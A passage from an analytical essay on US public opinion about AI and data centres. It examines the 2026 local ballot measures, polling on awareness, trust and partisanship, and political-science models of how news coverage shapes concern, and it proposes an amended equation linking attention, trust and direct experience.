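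But Republicans were also hearing different things from different leaders. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had supported expansion, halted new data centres in his state in August. Trump's closest followers did partly agree with him, with 53% of MAGA Republicans supporting more data centres nationally, compared with 30% of all adults.

### The ballot measures of 3 November

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and opponents of the centres won all but one. Ohio had 21 of them, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. Counts vary, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions.

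The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a proposal for extra review of industrial projects, including data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Their vote does not necessarily mean that they wanted a company to build there.

Most of the other measures fell short of a ban. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) suggests otherwise in its headline, but the article reports that at least six localities voted for bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes the most common approach as a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some measures last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons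 of water a day.

These votes are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because voters knew that the result could stop a project and the tax revenue that might come with it. But they are less representative of the country, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and so tended to appear where opponents were already organised. Capital B reports that 77% of voters sided against data centres. That is close to the national polls, which suggests that the places that voted were less unusual than one might expect.

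The issue's effect on other races is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the poll had asked them about that subject directly. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, yet voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a voter who blames data centres for a high electricity bill could reasonably name the cost of living as their main concern.

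Democrats who wanted a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. The Texas result is weak evidence of voters' views on data centres, though, because Abbott, the losing candidate, had already imposed a moratorium.

### How many opponents have seen a data centre?

Most people have little experience of data centres, even though the opinions described above look like judgements from experience. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, reported by Bove, only 8% knew there was a data centre near their home, and another 15% thought there might be one.

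The true figure is higher. Pew Research Center calculated in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre. Some people in the Milltown survey may have had a shorter distance in mind, but many Americans evidently live a few minutes' drive from a data centre without noticing it, so for them the issue is unobtrusive.

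Using a January survey, Pew also compared people who lived within five miles of an existing or planned data centre with people who did not. The two groups had similar views of the effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs. This is the clearest evidence against the prediction that neighbours would judge differently, but it is not conclusive. People five miles away cannot hear the cooling fans, and including them could hide a difference among the closest neighbours. Most existing data centres are also in cities, where people may hardly notice another large building.

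One poll does suggest that living very close to a data centre affects how people plan to vote. Mother Jones reports a YouGov/Economist survey in which the share of people living within about a mile of a data centre who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% between May and October. Nationally, the share rose from 53% to 55%. But few people in a national sample live that close to one. If 150 of them were polled each time, for example, the margin of error for the change would be about 11 points, which is larger than the 7-point rise.

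The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that local experience explains it. Heatmap Pro recorded a 33-point rise in opposition over the year. According to Pew, only 4% of Americans live near a planned data centre but not an existing one, so opposition would have risen by four points if every planned site had opened within the year and everyone newly living near one had turned against data centres.

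Electricity bills reach many more people than noise does. In a June poll reported by Reuters (2026), 77% of respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. But a household whose monthly bill goes from $150 to $170 cannot tell how much of the extra $20 comes from data centres and how much from storm repairs or new power lines. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in residential areas that host data centres, but says that in most of the country data centres have probably had less effect on prices than extreme weather or utilities' own investment.

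People therefore need others to explain what caused an effect they have felt themselves, and those explanations can be wrong. Researchers at Caltech think that misleading early reports may have exaggerated the worry about water, but that concern about electricity use is justified. Zucker's distinction needs refining because a bill can make people care about electricity prices without any news coverage, but framing can still determine whom they blame.

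Pew's two surveys allow a rough estimate of how much greater awareness contributed to the change. Between January and August, the share of adults who had heard a lot about data centres rose from 25% to 35%, and the share who had heard a little rose from 50% to 53%. In January, 63% of the first group and 48% of the second thought data centres mostly bad for the environment. If those percentages had stayed the same while awareness grew, the national figure in August would have been:

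0.35 × 63 + 0.53 × 48 = 47.5%

That is about eight points higher than in January, or roughly half of the actual rise. The rest came from people with the same level of awareness giving more negative answers than in January.

| Mostly bad for | January (%) | August (%) | Rise from greater awareness (points) | Rise from more negative views at each level of awareness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 54 | 8 | 7 |
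| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | 8 | 4 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 49 | 6 | 12 |

The last row adds up to 18 instead of 19 because of rounding. The split is only approximate, since people who began following the subject in the spring may have been inclined to dislike data centres anyway. Even so, more attention was associated with more opposition on an issue where Zucker would expect the news to matter less.

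### Opposition to the building or to AI?

People may be opposing data centres to express a view of AI. Miquel Vila, an analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that people with no data centre nearby oppose them as "the embodiment of AI" and believe that stopping them is the way to stop AI development.

ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a Public First poll that tested whether support for data centres depends on what they are used for. When the stated purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% supported building more of them in America and 24% were opposed. When it was training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against, so net support (the share in favour minus the share against) fell by 20 points. It fell by 26 points among people planning to vote Democratic and by 13 among those planning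 to vote Republican, which fits Democrats' greater worry about AI.

Changing the stated purpose may also have changed what people assumed about the building. Anyone who has read that AI uses enormous amounts of power could prefer a banking data centre because they imagine a smaller one. A better test would give both halves of the sample the same size, power demand and water use, and change only the purpose.

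In a randomised experiment for its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It found that people judged each of the other three by its own advantages and drawbacks but judged data centres as part of the AI industry. The researchers could randomise which facility people considered but not what they already thought of AI, so the result is stronger evidence that opinions of AI and data centres are linked than that one causes the other.

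Annenberg's surveys, however, suggest that growing unease about AI does not explain the rise in opposition to local data centres. That opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

Annenberg also found that heavy users of AI opposed data centres about as much as people who never use it (60% compared with 64%), although they were much less likely to expect AI to harm the country (29% compared with 54%). This is only weak evidence that opposition to data centres is unrelated to views of AI, because even a substantial link could produce a small gap between the two groups. If, for example, 80% of people who expect harm and 48% of everyone else opposed a local data centre, opposition would be about 65% among non-users and 57% among heavy users,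 a gap of eight points. Annenberg's gap was four points, with a margin of error of about seven, so the data are consistent with either a substantial link or none.

The findings are easier to reconcile if the level of opposition to data centres and its growth have different causes. Many Americans already felt uneasy about AI at the start of 2026 but had no obvious way to act on that feeling. Local campaigns and news coverage then drew their attention to specific projects they could oppose at local meetings. Opposition could rise quickly without anyone becoming more worried about AI.

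Evidence from abroad suggests that unease about AI does not by itself make people oppose data centres. In September, support for pausing AI was about the same in the United States, Canada and four European countries. Yet Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls strong opposition to data centres a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". Something in the United States, such as the pace of construction or the political fight over it, must have turned this shared unease into opposition.

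Ordinary reluctance to live beside a large building seems to explain only a small part of the opposition. In the October poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community, and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country. If people had mainly wanted the buildings to go somewhere else, the gap would have been much larger.

The compensation people would accept for a local data centre also helps show why they object, because people who object to its local effects are easier to compensate than people who object to AI on principle. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Most therefore treated the data centre as a burden they could be compensated for, though the rebate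 was hypothetical. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

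## Why attention predicts opinion poorly when people cannot check the claims

Opposition to data centres grew as people heard more about them, roughly as the attention equation (concern = a + b × attention) predicts. The share of Americans concerned about AI itself stayed at about half for three years, even as awareness kept growing. Voters can learn something about a data centre for themselves, but they cannot test a forecast that AI will escape human control. Even AI professionals struggle to keep up with the field. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 of them in 2021 and 2023 and found that they used competing frames to cope with the pace of new information.

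### More attention, same opinion

A warning can persuade only people who are not already worried. Suppose everyone hears a warning and it persuades one in ten of those who were not worried. The share of people who are worried rises by 8 percentage points if it started at 20%, but by only 3 if it started at 70%. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, 93% of his audience agreed with the extinction statement, so his talk could have raised agreement by at most seven points.

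More coverage could not win many new supporters for more AI regulation either. In *AI poll results* (2026), a YouGov poll from April, 75% of respondents wanted AI to be more regulated, 4% wanted it to be less regulated, 9% wanted no change, and 11% were not sure. More coverage could still make the 75% feel more strongly.

Media attention can also rise without reaching anyone new. If nearly all readers of AI news come from the same fifth of adults, doubling the number of stories mostly gives those people more to read, and by their tenth article on extinction they have probably already heard the argument.

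Supporters of the attention model can answer much of this by adding a ceiling on concern. That works well for the Harvard audience but less well for Pew's national figure, because the share of people who were mainly concerned stopped rising at about 52%. A ceiling there would mean that nearly half the public was not open to these messages, and supporters would need to explain why. They can also argue that attention may have deepened worry in ways Pew's question does not measure.

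### The same news, opposite reactions

The national average can also stay flat because groups move in opposite directions. If concern rises by 10 points in one half of the population and falls by 10 in the other, the change in the average is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Pew's results come close to this. From August 2023 to June 2026, concern fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats. An analyst who looked only at the national figure would estimate *b* at zero.

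The size of the gap between the parties can also mislead. Democrats overtook Republicans as the more worried party, but the gap shrank from 13 points to 7, which on its own looks like growing agreement. Researchers therefore have to record which party is more worried as well as how far apart they are.

Pew's figures do not show that the same news caused both changes. Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment is better evidence of such an effect, because people with different values read identical information and their opinions diverged.

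Outside experiments, Republicans and Democrats often follow different news, which gives the attention model a reasonable defence. If Republicans saw mostly reassuring stories and Democrats mostly alarming ones, both groups could be reacting to coverage in the same way, and the mistake would be counting all the stories together. This defence may be right, but it requires counting reassuring and alarming stories separately for each audience.

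The content of stories can also affect which policies people support. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Someone who only counted stories would treat a surge of such messages as more attention to AI and predict more concern.

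### How a message becomes an answer

Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), gives a more detailed account of what happens between a news story and a survey answer. His receive-accept-sample model has three steps:

1. Receive. The more closely people follow an issue, the more likely they are to come across a message about it and understand it. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain that reception also depends on the intensity of the message, so this is where the amount of coverage matters.
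2. Accept. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who doesn't know which party favours an idea cannot reject it for that reason.
3. Sample. When an interviewer asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind. Those they have thought about recently come to mind most easily.

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page summary, splits the third step in two and lists four axioms. In this account, coverage directly affects the first step, but its effect on opinion depends on the other steps.

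Suppose Republicans are exposed to a warning about AI that they could recognise as coming from Democrats. With invented figures, the first two steps might work like this:

| Interest in politics | Receive the warning | Accept it, if received | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

People with moderate interest in the news change their opinions most. Those with little interest rarely hear the warning, and those with a lot of interest recognise its source and reject it. If more attention simply meant more change in opinion, the people who follow the news most closely would change most.

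The model fits the history of American concern about AI fairly well. Concern rose in both parties in 2023, when neither had clearly claimed the issue and people had little partisan reason to reject what they heard. Their supporters moved apart later, as party leaders began to take different positions.

Leaders may also have been following their voters. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) stands by the core of the model but thinks his book exaggerated the power of leaders. Politicians often choose positions they expect the public to like, so their statements partly result from public opinion. Republican concern had already fallen by ten points when President Trump called the danger a hoax.

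### When it makes sense to trust a speaker

It can be rational to judge a claim by its speaker. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Nobody has the time or ability to investigate all such questions. Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe something if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. In his view, people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

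In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins model how people choose whom to believe. In their model, outlined in Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), a listener chooses between two options after hearing advice from a speaker who may lie. Without outside checks, the speaker can persuade the listener only if the listener thinks the speaker knows something useful and probably shares the listener's interests.

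A simplified example shows how much depends on shared interests. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and is sure that the speaker knows the answer. A speaker who shares the listener's interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. If *c* is the chance that they share interests, the chance of danger after a warning is:

0.25c ÷ (0.25c + 0.75 × (1 − c))

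With *c* at 0.8, the warning raises the listener's estimate to 57%, and with *c* at 0.5, the estimate stays at 25%. With *c* at 0.3, the formula gives 12.5%, as if the listener should believe the opposite of what the speaker says. But a speaker who expected that would change the message, so the listener would learn nothing. Lupia and McCubbins therefore find that persuasion requires *c* to be above 0.5.

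In this model, people who distrust a speaker ignore the message rather than shift their opinion in the opposite direction. A backlash is easier to explain when the speaker is addressing a different audience. A president addressing supporters does not adjust the message for opponents, so opponents may treat it as a guide to what they should reject.

Listeners who don't trust a speaker can rely instead on checks such as penalties for lying, a chance that someone will verify the statement, or something the speaker must give up to make it. In laboratory tests, Lupia and McCubbins asked people to predict coin tosses for a dollar each, with an adviser who might gain if they were right or if they were wrong. Lupia reports that people in a range of such experiments chose competently without knowing the details. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people about spending on prisons, some heard the view of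 the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue. Lupia concludes that the host's influence depended on how much listeners thought he knew and how often they agreed with him, and that ideology mattered through those two judgements.

Nobody can verify a forecast of extinction in time to reward or punish the person who made it. Listeners therefore have to rely much more on their opinion of the speaker, which can be wrong. If a trusted speaker persuades them of something false, they will choose badly.

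### When the experts disagree and some of them are sellers

Hardwig's argument works best when experts agree. When they disagree, he accepts that a layperson has no good way to decide and should suspend judgement or, if that isn't possible, admit that the choice has no rational basis. Someone who has suspended judgement may still pick an answer in a survey, especially if "don't know" is not an option.

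More news about current AI systems would not necessarily settle the argument about existential risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, but people who hear both sides can learn a lot about AI and still not know who is right.

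In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their record. Each is hard to apply to AI. Most listeners cannot assess the technical arguments, and well-qualified people disagree. A forecaster's record helps only once some of the forecasts can be checked, and even a good record of forecasting AI's abilities would not prove that someone is right about extinction.

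Counting experts is also less informative than it seems, because some may be repeating others. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and an expert is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. One warning raises the listener's estimate to 43%. A second expert who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to 69%, but one who just repeats the first would leave it at 43%. Similarly, fifty articles about one executive's warning provide roughly as much evidence as one article, even though they add fifty to a count of coverage.

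Hardwig accepts that bias can be a good reason not to defer to an expert. He thinks bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument for themselves. *Living with Ignorance* adds that an expert whose interests differ from the public's may not be deceiving anyone, but people have to take the possibility seriously. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, as did 5% of those paid for by drug companies.

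The dispute over Mythos showed that a warning about AI can help a company sell its product. If AI companies instead played down the dangers, like the drug companies, a warning from one would deserve extra weight because it would go against the company's interests. Listeners who suspect that warnings help sales may discount both warnings and reassurances and keep their existing opinions. That could help explain why years of statements by executives moved the national average so little.

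People cannot easily solve this problem by deferring to experts outside the companies. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge scenarios about AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, so people who deferred to them would become less worried. But the experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Hardwig's case for deference covers questions that evidence can answer, so it does not require the public to accept the experts' view of how much risk a benefit is worth.

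The attention model may still be useful in practice. If the same executives, scientists and politicians appear in the news in roughly the same proportions each month, average trust in them will not change much, and *b* may stay fairly steady. The model would become unreliable when a new speaker enters the debate or a familiar one changes sides, as when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026.

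### Answers made up during the interview

A survey may also record opinions that people did not have until the interviewer asked. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined repeated interviews with the same Americans, about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing.

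Converse explained this with a deliberately stark model. One group has a firm opinion that never changes, and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. If *s* is the share with firm opinions, the share taking the same side twice is *s* plus half of everyone else:

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.65

This gives *s* = 0.30, so on a typical question about 30% of people would have a real opinion and 70% would be guessing. Converse tested this explanation by checking whether people's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. They did, whereas the second answers should have been better predictors if people were gradually changing their minds. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, but less well on the others. Answers also tended to be less stable on subjects remote from people's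 lives.

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the political scientist Christopher Achen's view that people's survey answers change because the questions are vague, even though their attitudes are mostly stable. Zaller and Feldman propose instead that people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer according to whichever is on their mind. In their interviews, people explained what they were thinking as they answered questions on government policy. About 40% raised points on both sides in a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over two interviews a month apart. These people were not guessing, but they could still give different answers on different days.

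Pew's results on AI show little sign of the random answering that Converse described. People who chose at random among Pew's three answers would pick each about a third of the time. Only 9% said in 2026 that they were more excited than concerned, so at most 27% of respondents could have been answering at random. Others might have picked a safe answer without much thought, but most of the 52% who were more concerned than excited were not choosing at random.

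The wording of questions about AI still matters. *What Do People Really Think About AI*, a Substack post, compares two polls from 2025. Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, but Pew found far more people concerned than excited. The post also reports follow-up interviews in which people understood "AI" to mean different things. Someone can like a translation app and fear automated weapons, so both polls may be right. This supports Achen's point that survey questions are vague more than Converse's that many people lack real opinions.

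Support for a pause also varies between polls. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of Americans were in favour in the summer of 2025, compared with 48% in Politico's poll in September 2026. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea, and described a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place. Politico gave respondents the alternative of continuing development. The polls were more than a year apart, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but concern about AI did not fall by anywhere near 19 points over that time.

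However, adding arguments to a question does not always change the result much. In April 2023, pollsters split Americans into three groups and asked about a six-month pause with no introduction, with an argument in favour, or with arguments on both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%. In another survey, which offered a neutral answer, 51% supported a pause and 20% chose neutral. The choice of answers may affect measured support more than a sentence of argument does.

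Polls on regulation show a similar pattern. Three-quarters of people in the YouGov poll wanted more AI regulation, but the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported that 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Someone who wants a few more rules could say yes to the first question and no to the second.

Even when individual answers are unstable, the attention model can predict the national average better than it predicts any one person's opinion. If as many people switch towards concern as away from it, the changes cancel out and the average remains informative. Averaging does not remove a bias that affects everyone, though, so an analyst has to compare polls that used the same question.

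### Concern that goes no further

Even real and stable worry about AI may not affect politics, because people can still put other problems first, as they did in Gallup's poll.

Converse thought that each issue has an "issue public", the fairly small group who care about it enough to change their vote or write a letter. Suppose 70% of voters are worried about AI, but only one in ten of them would change their vote over it. If half of those already support the candidate who wants stricter rules, the candidate can gain only the other 3.5% of voters. That could decide a close election, but it is far less than 70%, and voters who care more about growth or competition with China may offset some of that gain.

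Opinions that people take from party leaders may matter even less. Zaller's 2012 essay discusses research by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller asks whether such opinions are just "lip service to party norms". Lenz's research was not about AI, but some of the partisan change in opinion on AI may be of this kind. If so, a ten-point shift in a survey could have little effect on an election.

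Zaller also gives an opposite example, in which President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls did not show so strong a commitment. Kennedy acted on what he thought voters would feel later, and Zaller thinks he may have been right. A politician could similarly worry that voters who rarely mention AI today would punish the government after a serious accident. Low salience therefore does not prove that concern is politically unimportant.

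Data centres show how concern can lead to action. On 3 November, voters in some places could decide directly whether to restrict them, without having to abandon their preferred candidate or party. Voters have had few such choices about AI in general. Attention may still predict which subjects people think are important, but a rise in concern need not produce a similar rise in votes or laws.

### Adding trust and experience

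A better equation would let the effect of attention depend on who is speaking and what people can see for themselves:

concern = a + b × attention × m × [(1 − e) × t + e × f]

Here *m* is 1 for an alarming message and −1 for a reassuring one. Trust in the speaker, *t*, runs from 1 (full trust) through 0 (people ignore the speaker) to −1 (people move against the message). Direct experience, *e*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to judge without relying on the speaker). Fit, *f*, is how well the message matches that experience, from −1 (clear conflict) to 1 (close match). The equation applies to one group and one kind of message at a time, and it still needs a ceiling.

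For a forecast of extinction, *e* is close to 0 and the part in square brackets is *t*. If *b* is 0.05 and there are 200 stories, the largest possible effect is 10 points. A group with *t* at 0.6 becomes 6 points more concerned, a group that ignores the speaker does not change, and a group with *t* at −0.6 becomes 6 points less concerned.

Suppose a president reassures supporters that data centres are good for their communities. With *t* at 0.8 and no direct experience, 200 stories would reduce concern by 8 points. But if electricity bills are rising, *e* might be 0.6 and *f* −0.5. The part in brackets becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.02, and concern falls by only 0.2 points. This would fit what happened among Republicans, whose opposition to data centres grew while their worry about AI in general fell.

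| Situation | Simple equation | Amended equation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming coverage doubles | Concern rises in every group | It rises where people trust the speakers, and may stay flat or fall elsewhere |
| The amount of coverage stays the same but the speaker changes | No change | Concern can change, and groups can swap direction |
| A distrusted company says AI is safe | More stories mean more concern | Little or no change |
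| A trusted leader contradicts what people see on their bills | More stories mean more concern | Much less reassurance than the leader could offer on extinction |

The evidence is stronger for the trust term than for the experience term. In the second nanotechnology experiment, changing who made each argument changed how people divided. The effect of direct experience is harder to isolate, because Pew found similar opinions among people who lived near data centres and people who did not. A household also needs someone to explain why its bill went up, so *f* partly depends on trust.

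The amended equation is also easier to misuse. It has so many adjustable terms that a researcher could explain almost any result after the fact, by deciding that people whose opinions changed must have trusted the speaker. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure trust and experience before the coverage begins and then predict which groups will change their opinions. National averages are not enough, because Pew has only six from 2021 to 2026 and the equation has more than six unknowns once it covers two parties and several speakers.

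The simple equation is still useful when these complications are small. If every group trusts the speakers equally, nobody has direct experience and all the messages are alarming, the amended equation becomes concern = a + (b × t) × attention, which differs from the original only in its slope. These conditions are most likely when a subject is new and party leaders have not taken sides. The United States was close to that situation in 2023, when the simple equation would have correctly predicted at least the direction of change in both parties.
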